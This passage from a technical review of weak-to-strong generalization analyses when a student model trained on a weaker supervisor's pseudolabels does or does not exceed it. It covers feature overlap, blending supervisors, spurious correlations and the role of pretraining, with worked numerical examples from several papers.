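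"Strong" may not be the right word for this student. It fits fewer components than its supervisor, and if it has unlimited pseudolabels, it must also have fewer features. Its advantage is that it is simple enough to leave out noise that the supervisor fitted.

### A supervisor with too few features

In another case the student is larger than the supervisor. A narrow supervisor makes an additional error because its features are a random selection. Wu and colleagues count this error as bias because it remains even when the labels have no noise. A wider student can reduce it if *b* is above α and both models satisfy several conditions on their sizes and penalties.

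For example, let α = 2, *b* = 4 and *n* = 1,000,000. The supervisor has *n*^0.3 features, or about 63. The student has *n*^0.6 features, or about 4,000, with a million pseudolabels and a penalty of about 4,000. Ignoring constants, the supervisor's error is *n*^(−0.6), or about 1/4,000, and the student's is *n*^(−0.8), or about 1/63,000. The student's rate is again the best possible for that truth.

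The components beyond the supervisor's first 63 contribute only about *n*^(−1.2) to its error, which is the square of the total. The rate formulas agree with the quadratic floor here. If *K* = *n*^z, a bias-dominated supervisor that a student can improve on has an exponent of at least α*z*, and the student's exponent is below 2α*z*. The student's exponent is therefore always less than twice its supervisor's. The previous example breaks this limit because the flat supervisor's exponent is zero and its student's is positive.

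### How much of this is proved

The rates come from a deterministic equivalent, like those of Oliveira and Paquette. Wu and colleagues prove that it approximates the errors of the random models, but their theorem allows a discrepancy that is typically around *n*^(−1/2) or larger. That is more than the student's error in both examples, so the proof doesn't establish those rates. It does cover some cases with much slower rates, including ones where the supervisor's error never falls and the student's falls at the best possible rate.

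The evidence for faster rates is the formula together with simulations. In a linear model with 20,000 components and 25 runs per setting, the measured errors closely matched the formula. One supervisor's error stayed flat while its student's error fell at the best rate. When the supervisor had the best penalty, no student had a better exponent. The formula also matched the errors of students trained on handwritten digits, but that experiment did not test the exponents.

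### Compared with true labels

*High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2024) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that training on another model's labels can reduce the error but can't improve the scaling law. Its student is a minimum-norm linear model with more features than labels. The supervisor can have any weights, and the paper compares the student with an identical one trained on the same number of true labels.

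Imperfect labels can be better than true ones here because the student has to fit everything in its labels. It recovers only a share *s* of each weight behind them, and what it can't fit with the right feature distorts its other weights. The ideal supervisor therefore enlarges the weights of strong features and shrinks those of weak ones. Suppose α = 2, the labels contain no noise, and a feature contributes 1 to the average square of the truth. With true labels, the formulas of Ildiz and colleagues then give an error of 2(1 − *s*)² from that feature. For a weak feature with *s* = 0.1, this error is 1.62, but it falls to 1 if the supervisor leaves the feature out of its labels. For a strong feature with *s* = 0.9, the error is 0.02, but it falls to about 0.012 if the supervisor makes the weight 10% too large.

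In one of Ildiz and colleagues' settings, α is 2 and the contributions to the truth fall as *i*^(−1.5). With unlimited features, their formulas imply that the ideal supervisor lowers the student's error by about 38%, and one that only drops the weak features lowers it by about 36%. These percentages are the same for any large number of labels, so the error still falls as *n*^(−1/2). They prove more generally that no supervisor can improve the exponent in this model. If the student has more labels than features, the best supervisor is the truth itself.

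Whether a student counts as a success depends on the baseline. If the error of the student trained on true labels is scaled to 1, the supervisor that drops weak features has an error of about 0.48 and its student about 0.64. That student does better than the one trained on true labels but worse than its own supervisor, so there is no weak-to-strong generalization in the usual sense.

Ildiz and colleagues' image experiment gave the opposite result. They fine-tuned ResNet-50, a pretrained image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, using labels from three much smaller networks. Every student was more accurate than its supervisor, but none did better than ResNet-50 trained on the true labels. They suggest that the small networks failed to drop the right features. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

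The two papers differ in more than their baseline. Ildiz and colleagues assume that label noise shrinks quickly enough not to affect the rate, which rules out a supervisor whose variance never falls. Wu and colleagues attribute the contrast to regularization and overparameterization, and their theorem does imply that a wide student without a penalty can't improve on the exponent of a variance-dominated supervisor. In both papers, pseudolabels never give a better exponent than the best one available from true labels. The student of Wu and colleagues gains only because its supervisor made poor use of its true labels.

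### Three results that seem to conflict

We can now compare the quadratic floor with the two results that appear to contradict it:

| | Quadratic floor | Near-random supervisor | Supervisor that never improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of error | Squared error | Right or wrong | Squared error |
| Why the supervisor errs | Too few hidden units, with unlimited correct labels | Too few correct labels for its number of features | Noisy labels and too little regularization |
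| What the student receives | Raw predictions | Labels of +1 or −1 | Raw predictions |
| Best outcome for the student | Error of about *L*² | Accuracy approaches 100% | Error approaches zero |

Medvedev et al. conclude that a student cannot "boost" a supervisor that is slightly better than chance, but Wu and Sahai describe a student that becomes accurate with such a supervisor. Their different measures of error are enough to reconcile these results. Predictions that are too small, as in Xue and colleagues' example, keep the squared error above zero but can still have the right sign.

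Turning the supervisor's scores into labels of +1 or −1 matters less than it might seem, because training on the raw scores would lead to the same signs. If a supervisor is right 60% of the time, its labels have a squared error of 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, which is worse than the error of 1 from always predicting zero. These labels are not shrinkage optimal, so the floor doesn't apply to them. But a student that learnt only the part of the labels that follows the truth would predict 0.2 times the right answer. It would classify every input correctly, even though its squared error would still be 0.64.

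The supervisor that never improves needs a different explanation, because its student's squared error does approach zero. This supervisor is not shrinkage optimal either. In the worked example, where the truth has an average square of about 1.2, multiplying the supervisor's predictions by 0.55 would reduce its error from 1 to about 0.55. But a student that removed all the noise from these shrunken labels would predict only 0.55 times the truth, with an error of about 0.25, whereas it could recover the whole truth from the original labels. How well the student can do depends on how much of the truth the supervisor's predictions contain, and the supervisor's own error is a poor guide to that.

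Some of this explanation is established and some is inference. Medvedev et al. prove their floor for squared error and only under shrinkage optimality. Oliveira and Paquette reach the same floor when limited width is the supervisor's only source of error, and conclude that the student can suppress the supervisor's variance but can't recover what the supervisor could not represent. Wu and colleagues identify excess variance as the reason a student can overtake a supervisor that never improves. The inferences are that the error measure helps reconcile the floor with the classification theorem and that thresholding is not essential. Both follow from simple arithmetic, not from a theorem that covers both settings.

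### Errors that change from one supervisor to the next

Xu and colleagues average over all the supervisors that the same training could have produced, which removes the error that varies between supervisors and leaves the error they share. We can divide the error the same way here, where a new supervisor would have a new sample of labels, a new draw of random features, or both.

When limited width is the only problem, the common part is at least the square of the supervisor's error, which explains the floor. For the supervisor that fits noisy labels exactly, the common part shrinks towards zero as the data grow, although the total error stays at 1. The average score of many near-random supervisors would be too small but have the right sign. In all three models, the best student comes close to what the average supervisor would predict, and this requires training only one supervisor.

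Someone who can retrain the supervisor can estimate the two parts of its error. If two supervisors trained on separate samples have an average squared difference of 0.18, the part that varies is half of that, or 0.09. This estimate needs no correct labels beyond those used for training. If each supervisor's error, measured on a small set of correct labels, is 0.25, the common part is 0.16. A student that only removes variation can't be expected to do better than 0.16, and may do worse because it keeps any noise in the components it fits. Splitting a fixed set of labels in two also makes each supervisor noisier than one trained on all of them.

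For language models, the part of the error shared by supervisors may well be larger than the part that varies, as the experiments of Xu and colleagues suggest. The keyword rule for film reviews is the extreme case, because it has no training sample and so none of its error varies. The student models of Lang and colleagues still corrected many of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews by treating similar reviews alike. Averaging over supervisors could not have corrected those mistakes.

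## Settings in which the student fails to exceed its supervisor

Even with the right number of pseudolabels, a student can fail to exceed its supervisor because it shares the supervisor's errors, because the two models learn from different mixtures of inputs, or because the student represents too little of the task before training.

### Errors along shared features

Two models may both be able to represent the right answer but use different features to do so. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of recognizing a car's brand in a photograph, where the student uses the logo and the supervisor uses the car's design. Because the supervisor was trained on noisy labels, it has learnt some false patterns in the design. The resulting wrong labels are close to random for a student that uses only logos, so they average out. A student that also used the design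 would learn the same false patterns.

Dong and colleagues derive a formula for linear models on fixed pretrained features. The supervisor's features span *d_w* independent directions, and it trains on *n* labels with noise variance σ². The student's features span *d_s* directions, and it trains on *N* pseudolabels. Both models can represent the truth almost exactly, so label noise causes nearly all of the error. The overlap *k* adds up the squared cosines of the angles between the two sets of directions, so a direction that both models use counts as 1 and a pair at 60 degrees counts as 0.25. Up to constant factors,

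supervisor's error = σ² × d_w/n

student's error = σ² × [k/n + (d_s/N) × (d_w − k)/n].

The student inherits all of the error along shared directions and multiplies the rest by *d_s*/*N*. Suppose σ² = 1, *n* = 1,000 and *N* = 4,000. A supervisor with 100 directions then has an error of 0.1, and the student's error depends mostly on the overlap:

| Student's directions | Overlap with the supervisor | Student's error |
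|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 40 | 40 | 0.041 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.1 |

The last two students can copy their supervisor completely and gain nothing, even though one of them has 100 extra directions.

More pseudolabels barely help once the overlap is large. In the third row, ten times as many pseudolabels would lower the error only from 0.0406 to 0.0401, while doubling the supervisor's correct labels would halve the error. This suggests that the failure can be recognized by measuring the student's error on a small set of correct labels. The error stops falling as the student receives more pseudolabels, but falls when the supervisor receives more training data. Like the measure of Xue and colleagues, the overlap can be estimated from the two models' features without labels.

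Dong and colleagues prove the formula for normally distributed features and report supporting experiments on synthetic regression and on vision and language tasks. They also cite experiments by Goel and others in which students gained less from supervisors more similar to them. The formula covers only errors from label noise, but a student can also inherit other errors, such as the clustered mistakes that violate expansion.

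### A less accurate supervisor with a better student

Li and Cai give an exact result for any kind of error. Their student is the best fit to unlimited pseudolabels within a linear class, and the errors are squared errors. They split the supervisor's error into an inherited part, which the student can represent, and a filtered part, which it cannot. If *A* is the error of the same student trained on correct labels, then

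student's error = A + inherited part

gain = filtered part − A.

A supervisor with a large error can be the better choice if the student filters out most of that error. Suppose the true rating of a film review is 3 + 1.5*u* + 0.5*v* stars, where *u* is +1 for a warm tone and −1 for a cold one, and *v* is +1 or −1 depending on something the student's features don't capture. The two variables are independent, and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The student can use only *u*, so *A* = 0.5² = 0.25.

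| | Labels | Supervisor's error | Student's prediction | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3 + 0.8*u* + 0.5*v* | 0.49 | 3 + 0.8*u* | 0.74 |
| Supervisor 2 | 3 + 1.4*u* − 0.4*v* | 0.82 | 3 + 1.4*u* | 0.26 |

Supervisor 1 is more accurate than Supervisor 2, but it underestimates the effect of tone, and its student inherits this mistake. The student also loses the correct information about *v*, so it does worse than its supervisor. Supervisor 2 gets the effect of *v* backwards, but its student drops *v* and is far more accurate than either supervisor.

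Blending the two supervisors' labels to maximize accuracy doesn't solve the problem. The most accurate blend gives Supervisor 1 a weight of about 64% and has an error of 0.34, lower than either supervisor's. But a student trained on the blend has an error of 0.48, compared with 0.26 for a student of Supervisor 2 alone. Li and Cai prove that this kind of blending can make the student's error above *A* larger than necessary by an arbitrarily large factor, and in our example the factor is about 23.

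Choosing the supervisor with the largest gain would also be a mistake. A third supervisor with labels 3 + 0.8*u* − 1.2*v* has an error of 3.38, and its student has an error of 0.74. The gain of 2.64 is by far the largest of the three, but only because the supervisor's own error is so large.

To detect the problem, we need to compare the trained students, not the supervisors, on correct labels. Fortunately, this may not take many labels. Training a linear student on a blend of labels gives the same result as blending the students trained on each set, so choosing among *m* supervisors requires estimating at most *m* − 1 unknown numbers. With *n* correct labels and unlimited unlabelled data, Li and Cai bound the expected excess error by

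V(m − 1)/n,

where *V* is an upper limit on the average squared label for any given input. If we measure ratings from the midpoint of three stars, *V* is 4. With 100 correct ratings, we could therefore choose a blend of two supervisors whose student is, on average, within 0.04 of the best possible. The number of features that the student has doesn't matter.

These results are theorems, and Li and Cai's experiments are all synthetic. In one of them, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the errors pointed equally in all directions, but only 0.34 when they had more structure. Li and Cai leave open how often the two rankings differ in practice.

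### Different mixtures of inputs

So far, both models' inputs have come from the same population. *Does Weak-to-Strong Generalization Happen Under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2026) studies what happens when the populations differ. A *spurious correlation* is a pattern that accompanies the right answer in most of the data but does not determine it. For example, most photographs of cows show pastures and most photographs of camels show deserts. The *minority group* consists of the exceptions, such as cows in deserts.

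In their model, the right answer depends only on core features, such as the shape of the animal. Both models also have features that combine the core features with group features, such as the background. Let *L* be the minority's share of the supervisor's labelled data, *U* its share of the pseudolabelled data and *T* its share of the test data. Let *M* be the squared distance between the two groups in the supervisor's group features, divided by the variance within each group. In the simplest case, the student shares none of the supervisor's group features and has unlimited pseudolabels. The formulas of Liu and colleagues then become

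supervisor's error = b × [p + (T − L)²M]

student's error = b × [1 + (U − L)²M],

where *p* is the supervisor's number of features per core feature and is at least 2. The factor *b* is the noise variance times the number of core features, divided by the number of correct labels.

If *U* = *L*, the student always gains. Otherwise the student's error grows with the square of the difference between them, for the same reason that a fitted line becomes less reliable further from the average of its data points. The student has no access to the supervisor's group features, so it learns the supervisor's average behaviour over the pseudolabelled data. If the mixture has changed, the supervisor's training labels determine that average less precisely.

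One example from the paper has *L* = 0.4 and *U* = 0.1, with a balanced test set (*T* = 0.5). The student then fails if *M* is more than 12.5(*p* − 1), however many pseudolabels it receives. With *p* = 2, *M* = 20 and *b* = 0.01, the supervisor's error is 0.022 and the student's is:

| Minority share of the pseudolabelled data | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| 0.3 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
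| 0.2 | 0.018 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 0.028 | −0.006 |
| 0 | 0.042 | −0.020 |

If the two models share some group features, the best value of *U* can move away from *L*, and the gain is generally smaller.

The formulas probably exaggerate the effect when the groups are far apart. In them, the supervisor's error on the minority grows without limit as *M* increases, even if half of its training data come from that group. But a supervisor trained on two distant groups of equal size can fit each one almost separately, so its error on either should stay bounded. The formulas seem to omit the variance that the distance between the groups adds to the group features. If we include this variance and assume that the student's own group features have the same average in both groups, the student in the 0.1 row has an error of about 0.013 and the supervisor about 0.021. The mismatch then reduces the gain by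 about 30%.

Even with this correction, a larger mismatch makes the student less accurate than its supervisor. If the minority makes up 5% of the labelled and test data but half of the pseudolabelled data, the student's error is about 0.031, compared with 0.020 for the supervisor. Liu and colleagues' simulations matched their formulas as printed, so the simulations may have shifted the average of the group features directly instead of mixing two separate groups.

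Their experiments on real images do not depend on this detail. They used four datasets in which, for instance, the background usually indicates the type of bird or other object. The minority made up 5% or less of each original training set. Supervisors and students came from five pretrained image models, and only their final layers changed during training. Accuracy on a balanced test set followed the predicted pattern:

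- When the supervisor's labelled data were balanced, the average gain rose as the pseudolabelled data became more balanced.
- When the labelled data had the original skew, the average gain was positive on all four datasets if the pseudolabelled data had the same skew, but fell as they became more balanced.

The second result is surprising because balanced data usually help a model avoid spurious correlations. Here they also shift the student's training away from the inputs where its supervisor is most reliable.

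Both theory and experiment therefore support this failure, although the experiments more often show the gain shrinking than disappearing. We can check for it without correct labels by comparing the two sets of inputs. If annotations show which group each input belongs to, we can compare the minority shares directly. Otherwise, we can train a classifier to tell the two sets apart, and if it succeeds, their mixtures differ in some way. However, the difference may be harmless, and someone who receives a finished supervisor may not have its training data. Measuring accuracy separately for each group on a small set of correctly labeled examples would then be more informative.

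### Retraining on confident examples

Liu and colleagues propose a remedy that requires no group annotations. After ordinary training on the pseudolabels, they keep the examples on which the student is most confident and retrain it on those. They also replace cross-entropy with the *generalized cross-entropy* loss,

(1 − P^q)/q,

where *P* is the probability that the student gives to the pseudolabel and *q* is between 0 and 1. As *q* approaches zero, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. If the student gives a pseudolabel a probability of 0.01, the ordinary loss is 4.6, but the generalized loss with *q* = 0.5 is only 1.8. Pseudolabels that the student finds very unlikely therefore have less influence.

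In the two settings with the largest mismatch, where one dataset was balanced and the other had its original skew, retraining improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The mean relative improvement was between 4.3% and 11.7%, depending on the dataset, and accuracy on the worst group rose by 21.1% on the bird images. These improvements are measured against a student without retraining, so they do not show how often the retrained student outperforms its supervisor.

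When the labelled data had the original skew and the pseudolabelled data were balanced, selecting confident examples mattered much more than changing the loss. Without the selection, average accuracy was 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points lower, while reverting to ordinary cross-entropy lowered it by at most one point. The confident subset contained fewer minority examples, so its mixture was closer to that of the labelled data. The remedy works partly by making the pseudolabelled data less balanced, as the theory implies it should.

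### What the student must already represent

In all the failures above, the student's pretrained features are good enough for the task. Two papers from May 2026 cover the case where they are not. In both, the right answer is a function only of the input's position along one direction, or a sum of several such functions. To learn a task, the student has to find the right direction. Its *alignment* is the cosine of the angle between its own direction and the right one.

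With *d* input features, a random direction has an alignment of about 1/√*d*, or 0.01 if *d* is 10,000. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider tasks in which the training signal is proportional to the square of the alignment or a higher power. At an alignment of 0.01, the signal's strength is at most about 0.0001, and random noise overwhelms it. They adapt an earlier theorem to show that if the number of training examples grows only in proportion to *d*, a randomly initialized student makes no progress in the limit, even with correct labels. It therefore can't outperform a supervisor whose alignment stays above some fixed positive value.

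They model pretraining as finding the direction in which unlabelled inputs vary most. This helps if that direction stands out clearly and is close to the right one. The student then starts in a region where, on average, training on weak labels pulls it towards the truth. If *D* is the distance between the student's direction and the right one, both taken as vectors of length 1, the pull is at least

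μD² − φD,

where *μ* measures how strongly correct labels would pull and *φ* limits how much the supervisor's errors can distort the pull. The first term is larger only when *D* is above *φ*/*μ*. Their bound on the student's final squared distance therefore has a floor of 2*φ*²/*μ*², plus a term that depends on the step size. If *φ*/*μ* = 0.2, the floor is 0.08, which corresponds to an alignment of 0.96. More pseudolabels don't lower it.

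This theorem can show that the student ends up closer to the truth than its supervisor only if the supervisor lies outside the favourable region. Training on the supervisor's labels would not change a student identical to the supervisor. If the supervisor lies inside the region, the inequality above therefore puts its squared distance from the truth at *φ*²/*μ*² or less, which is at most half of the floor in the student's bound. For three common types of curve, the proof guarantees a region with a radius of only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees around the right direction, although students in simulations succeeded from up to about 50 degrees away.

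Yao and colleagues also tested 154 pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, two openly available language models. Supervisors with about one billion parameters labelled which of two chatbot replies was more helpful or more harmless. Students from the earliest checkpoints, such as the first 15 of Pythia, failed to outperform their supervisor. Later ones improved and eventually outperformed it, after which their accuracy fluctuated without a clear trend. This is good evidence that pretraining matters for these tasks, but some students can outperform their supervisor without it, such as the random feature networks of Medvedev et al.

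### Knowing the subspace but not the direction

Awano and Suzuki (2026) prove in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a student can start with much less information. It needs to represent a subspace, a smaller set of directions that contains the right one, but it doesn't need to know which one is right. In their simulation, the inputs have 1,024 features and the subspace has 128 dimensions. A random direction in the subspace has an alignment of about 0.09 with the right one, which is an angle of roughly 85 degrees.

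This is possible because of a different training procedure, in which the student generates its own inputs, nearly all within the subspace, and the supervisor labels them. The student then trains on a nonlinear transformation of those labels, which makes the signal proportional to the alignment rather than to a higher power of it. For a subspace of dimension *s*, the number of training steps grows as *s*^1.5, up to logarithmic factors, and doesn't otherwise depend on the number of input features.

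There is again a floor on the student's accuracy. Its guaranteed misalignment, which is 1 minus the alignment, can't fall below the order of the largest of these quantities:

- the supervisor's prediction error on the task
- the supervisor's own misalignment
- the share of the generated inputs that belong to other tasks.

In the simulation, 10% of the inputs came from another task. Student neurons that started with enough alignment and had output weights with suitable signs reached an alignment of about 0.95.

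The theorem doesn't show that the student becomes better than its supervisor at the task, because the supervisor's misalignment is part of the floor. Awano and Suzuki call the student stronger because it learns the task while keeping its features for other tasks, which the specialized supervisor never had. In their simulation, ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels instead pulled features for a related task towards the new task. That comparison also changed the inputs and removed the transformation of the labels, so we can't attribute the difference to the weak supervisor alone. The proof covers only the directions in the network's first layer, and it remains open whether the student's final predictions on other tasks would also stay accurate.

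The evidence for this failure consists of theorems for simplified networks and an experiment on real language models. The most useful warning sign is the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the student's frozen features with correct labels. For Pythia on the harmlessness task, this accuracy explained about 90% of the variation in the students' results and predicted them better than the pretraining loss did. The relationship is strong partly because the students were also linear classifiers on the same frozen features. Training a student on correct labels is still a sensible test to run before collecting pseudolabels. If the student can't match its supervisor with a reasonable number of correct labels, the pretrained features are probably inadequate. If it does well with correct labels but not with pseudolabels, shared errors or a mismatch between the datasets are more likely causes.
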